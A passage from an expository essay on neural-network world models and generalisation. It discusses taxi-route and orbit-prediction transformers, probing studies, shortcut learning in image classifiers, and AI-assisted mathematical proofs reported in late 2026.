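The same researchers trained three networks, including the Manhattan taxi network described earlier, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each network received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, such as "north, north-east, east", and predicted the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and the third from random walks.

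The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with another legal one, chosen at random. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

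Vafa and colleagues found the impossible streets mentioned earlier when they tried to reconstruct a map from the random-walk network's routes. To check whether occasional errors could explain them, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and got a much more sensible map. But this comparison rules out only random errors. A network that failed to track its position on particular kinds of route could also produce a tangled map.

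In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network and could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its layer 18 activations with at least 90% accuracy. To check that the network used this information, they chose cases where the taxi was one turn from its destination and edited the activations to represent a different intersection, also one turn away. In 93% of 200 trials, the network produced the turn that would have been right from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of trials when the edit used a random intersection.

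The network represents far more intersections than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. This does little harm while the signal for the taxi's current position is strong. The signal weakens when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go. Such cases made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the researchers' long-route test. Signals for other intersections then interfere, and the network may output a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one.

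Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the correct position after every turn. On long routes, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. On a severe test with detours, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, eliminating only about a quarter of the failures. The network therefore makes some of its mistakes because it loses its place, but probably not all of them.

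The two networks trained on shortest routes fit the warning about missing structure much better:

| Training routes | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues' probes identified the current intersection for more than 90% of examples in both of the weaker networks. An average over typical routes can evidently be high even when most intersections are hard to identify reliably. The stricter measure would have been a useful warning, but it is hard to say how much the map itself matters, because random walks also contain more of the strange routes that detours create, which could improve both the map and the driving. Two smaller networks trained on random walks had maps about as good as the large one's but succeeded on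 77.5% and 78.5% of routes with detours.

Language models trained on ordinary text also contain something like a map. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations for their names. When they left whole countries out of the probes' training, the probes placed those countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Coordinates can also be read from the taxi network's activations, with an R² of 0.988, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses them. They did show that it uses intersections and a "compass" that points towards the destination. Similarly, we cannot infer that a language model would plan a good route just because we can read coordinates from its activations.

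### Orbits and the law behind them

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force:

F ∝ m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law of force. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

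The researchers then trained the network further to predict forces, and looked for a formula that described its answers. They found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

which does not even depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the right law from a model that received the true masses, positions and speeds. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one law.

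However, further training changes a network, so this test may damage what it is meant to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but first applied a linear probe to the unchanged network. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to read. After they trained the whole network further, the correlation between its answers and the true force was 0.05.

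The test can also err in the other direction. Internò and colleagues used linear probes on networks that predicted supernova explosions badly and found almost no information about energy. Further training raised the correlation to 0.71, which would have made it look as if the network had already learned how explosions work.

The linear probe for force was still wrong by about 25% on average, so the original network had at most a rough version of the law. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more related than those for distant bins, and by the end the network had learned their order only coarsely.

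Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions the networks could see. Two are enough to apply Newton's law, because over a short time Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2·r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a·Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last, where a is the acceleration due to gravity, bends it towards the star. With more positions, a network can fit an ellipse and follow it round. The researchers used linear probes to look for both methods, and obtained these R² values:

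| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Someone who looked only for forces would have rated the second network worse, but it predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the first network would do better in situations unlike the training data. This is plausible. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, the old ellipse would be useless, while the force method would need only two positions after the collision.

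The orbit studies therefore give the warning limited support. The network did not need Newton's law to predict more orbits of the same kind, and it failed when the task changed to predicting forces. But the further training may have caused much of that failure, and nobody has shown whether the original network used its rough information about force.

### Readable rules that fail

In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a popular collection had the tag in a lower corner. A map of the pixels that most influenced the classifier's decision highlighted the tag instead of the horse. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer found a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

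Although the example often appears in discussions of neural networks, this classifier was an older type of model. A neural network tested on the same pictures looked mainly at the horse and rider. Both did well on the standard test images, which came from the same source and had the same tags. The classifier's reliance on the tag was easy to identify and correctly indicated where it would fail. It generalised poorly because it relied on the tag.

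Internò and colleagues found a comparable shortcut in the orbit network. Its original training data covered stars of many masses, but every star in the further training data had a mass of exactly 1. During the further training, the units that changed most lost information about the planet's speed and distance, while the masses stayed as readable as before. A researcher who probed only for mass would have found that the network clearly represented a quantity in Newton's law, even though it could no longer apply the law.

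A network can also represent something correctly, use it, and still fail. The two taxi networks trained on shortest routes had working compasses that represented the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the compass direction, the taxi followed the new direction to within about 26° in one network and 23° in the other, compared with 18° in the random-walk network. But the two shortest-route networks completed almost no routes with heavy detours, since the direction of the destination is little help if a network can't identify which streets are available.

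Some structure that looks like a shortcut may be harmless. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned Othello and trained them to reconstruct the board. The incorrect reconstructions often allowed exactly the same moves as the true boards, which they took as a sign that the networks had learned only enough of the board to choose a legal move. The taxi network also groups intersections by their legal turns, but it distinguishes the intersections within each group. If it confuses two intersections in the same group, the next turn is still legal, and it can use its record of earlier positions to recover.

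### Patterns that people cannot see

An experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, also from 2019, shows that a network can generalise from patterns that mean nothing to people. They started with the photographs in CIFAR-10 and an ordinary trained classifier. For each photograph x, they chose a new label t at random and searched for a very small change δ that made the classifier label x + δ as t. They then stored the changed picture with the new label. A picture labelled "ship" might still look exactly like a dog to a person.

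Nearly all of these pictures seemed to have the wrong label, yet a network trained from scratch on them correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs. Guessing would give 10%. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of ships and help to identify them.

A stricter version replaced each label with the next one in the list, so every cat was labelled a deer and every dog a frog. The visible shapes now consistently matched the wrong label. A network that learned from them would call ordinary dogs frogs and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%.

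Some units may seem meaningless because they respond to patterns that people do not notice, such as a faint texture. The pictures that activate such a unit most will appear to have nothing in common, so a search for readable features would miss it, even if it helps the network classify new photographs.

The test photographs came from the same source as the originals, so this is in-distribution generalisation. But the same patterns are fragile, because anyone who knows how to change them can fool the network without visibly changing the picture. A network that relied only on shapes would be much harder to fool, but it would also lose information that is useful on ordinary photographs.

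### Proofs that nobody had found

The mathematical results of late 2026 are the hardest cases for the warning. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns how closely the number of primes follows a simple estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

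Two weeks later, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. A Lean proof establishes that at least one such space exists.

No one has a complete account of how these models work inside, and Anthropic's own interpretability team has found it difficult to produce one. Researchers can read some parts, such as the curve that represents character counts, so the lack of a complete account doesn't mean theyesearched the models and found no structure. It does mean that a model can contribute to very difficult new work while most of its computation remains unread.

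In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, even the proof is hard to read, though it is correct. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

These results show what a model can achieve with help, not what a network can do in a single pass through its layers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A checker also makes long arguments much more feasible. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, an argument of 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no mistake.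 With a checker that catches every wrong step and lets the model try again, the model needs only about ten extra attempts, but something other than the checker still has to propose steps worth checking.

### Is a new proof an interpolation?

This evidence doesn't bear on three of the five senses of interpolation. Exact fit concerns only the training data, the weighted-sum formula can hold whether or not a network proves theorems, and a model probably leaves the convex hull of its training data even on ordinary questions.

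The proofs most directly challenge the claim in its closeness sense. No training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the model could not have reached one by slightly changing a known solution. Each step may still have been close to a familiar one. If there are ten familiar steps to choose from at every point, a 20-step argument can go in 10²⁰ ways, far more than any training set could contain. A model could therefore stay close to its examples at every step and still produce an argument unlike any of them. The claim can still hold for individual steps, but then it does not imply that the model is limited to problems like those it has seen.

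The proofs may also lie between known ones on a latent manifold of mathematical arguments. This idea has some support, because the new work draws on existing ideas. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) describes two proofs from OpenAI. One uses "lasagna modules", a tool for studying four-dimensional spaces that Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined, and follows a research programme that Morrison helped to develop. The other uses monopoles and is the one with a Lean proof. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work. But nobody described the manifold before the proofs appeared, and if we can choose it afterwards, almost any success will lie between earlier ones on some manifold. The claim would be testable if someone specified the manifold first and used it to predict which open problems a model will fail to solve.

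The proofs show that systems built on neural networks can solve problems whose solutions lie beyond what people already know, contrary to a common practical conclusion from the interpolation view. They don't show that networks extrapolate reliably, because a system may fail any number of times before it produces a successful proof. The taxi networks failed on detours that a driver with a map would find easy.

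### Fracture at the edge of knowledge

Kumar and colleagues predicted that fractured representations would do the most harm at the frontiers of knowledge. A problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years is clearly at such a frontier. If today's models have badly fractured representations of mathematics, the harm is evidently not enough to prevent major discoveries.

Nobody has measured how fractured these models are, so the prediction could fail for two reasons. The models may have unified representations of mathematics because they train on so much of it, as Sheppard and colleagues' view of well-covered topics would suggest. Or the representations may be fractured, but repeated attempts and reliable checking may make up for it. In that case, we should expect more trouble at the frontiers of fields where nobody can check an answer quickly, such as history or much of biology.

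The length of the Riemann proof is weak evidence for fracture. A model that grasped one unifying idea could perhaps have written a shorter argument, but Lean proofs spell out details that mathematicians normally skip, Alpöge's archive also proves a more general result, and a well-organised representation can produce a long proof. A better test would be to state the same new theorem in several unfamiliar notations. A model that could prove it in one notation but consistently failed in the others would be making the same kind of mistake that GPT-3 made with pencils and chickens.
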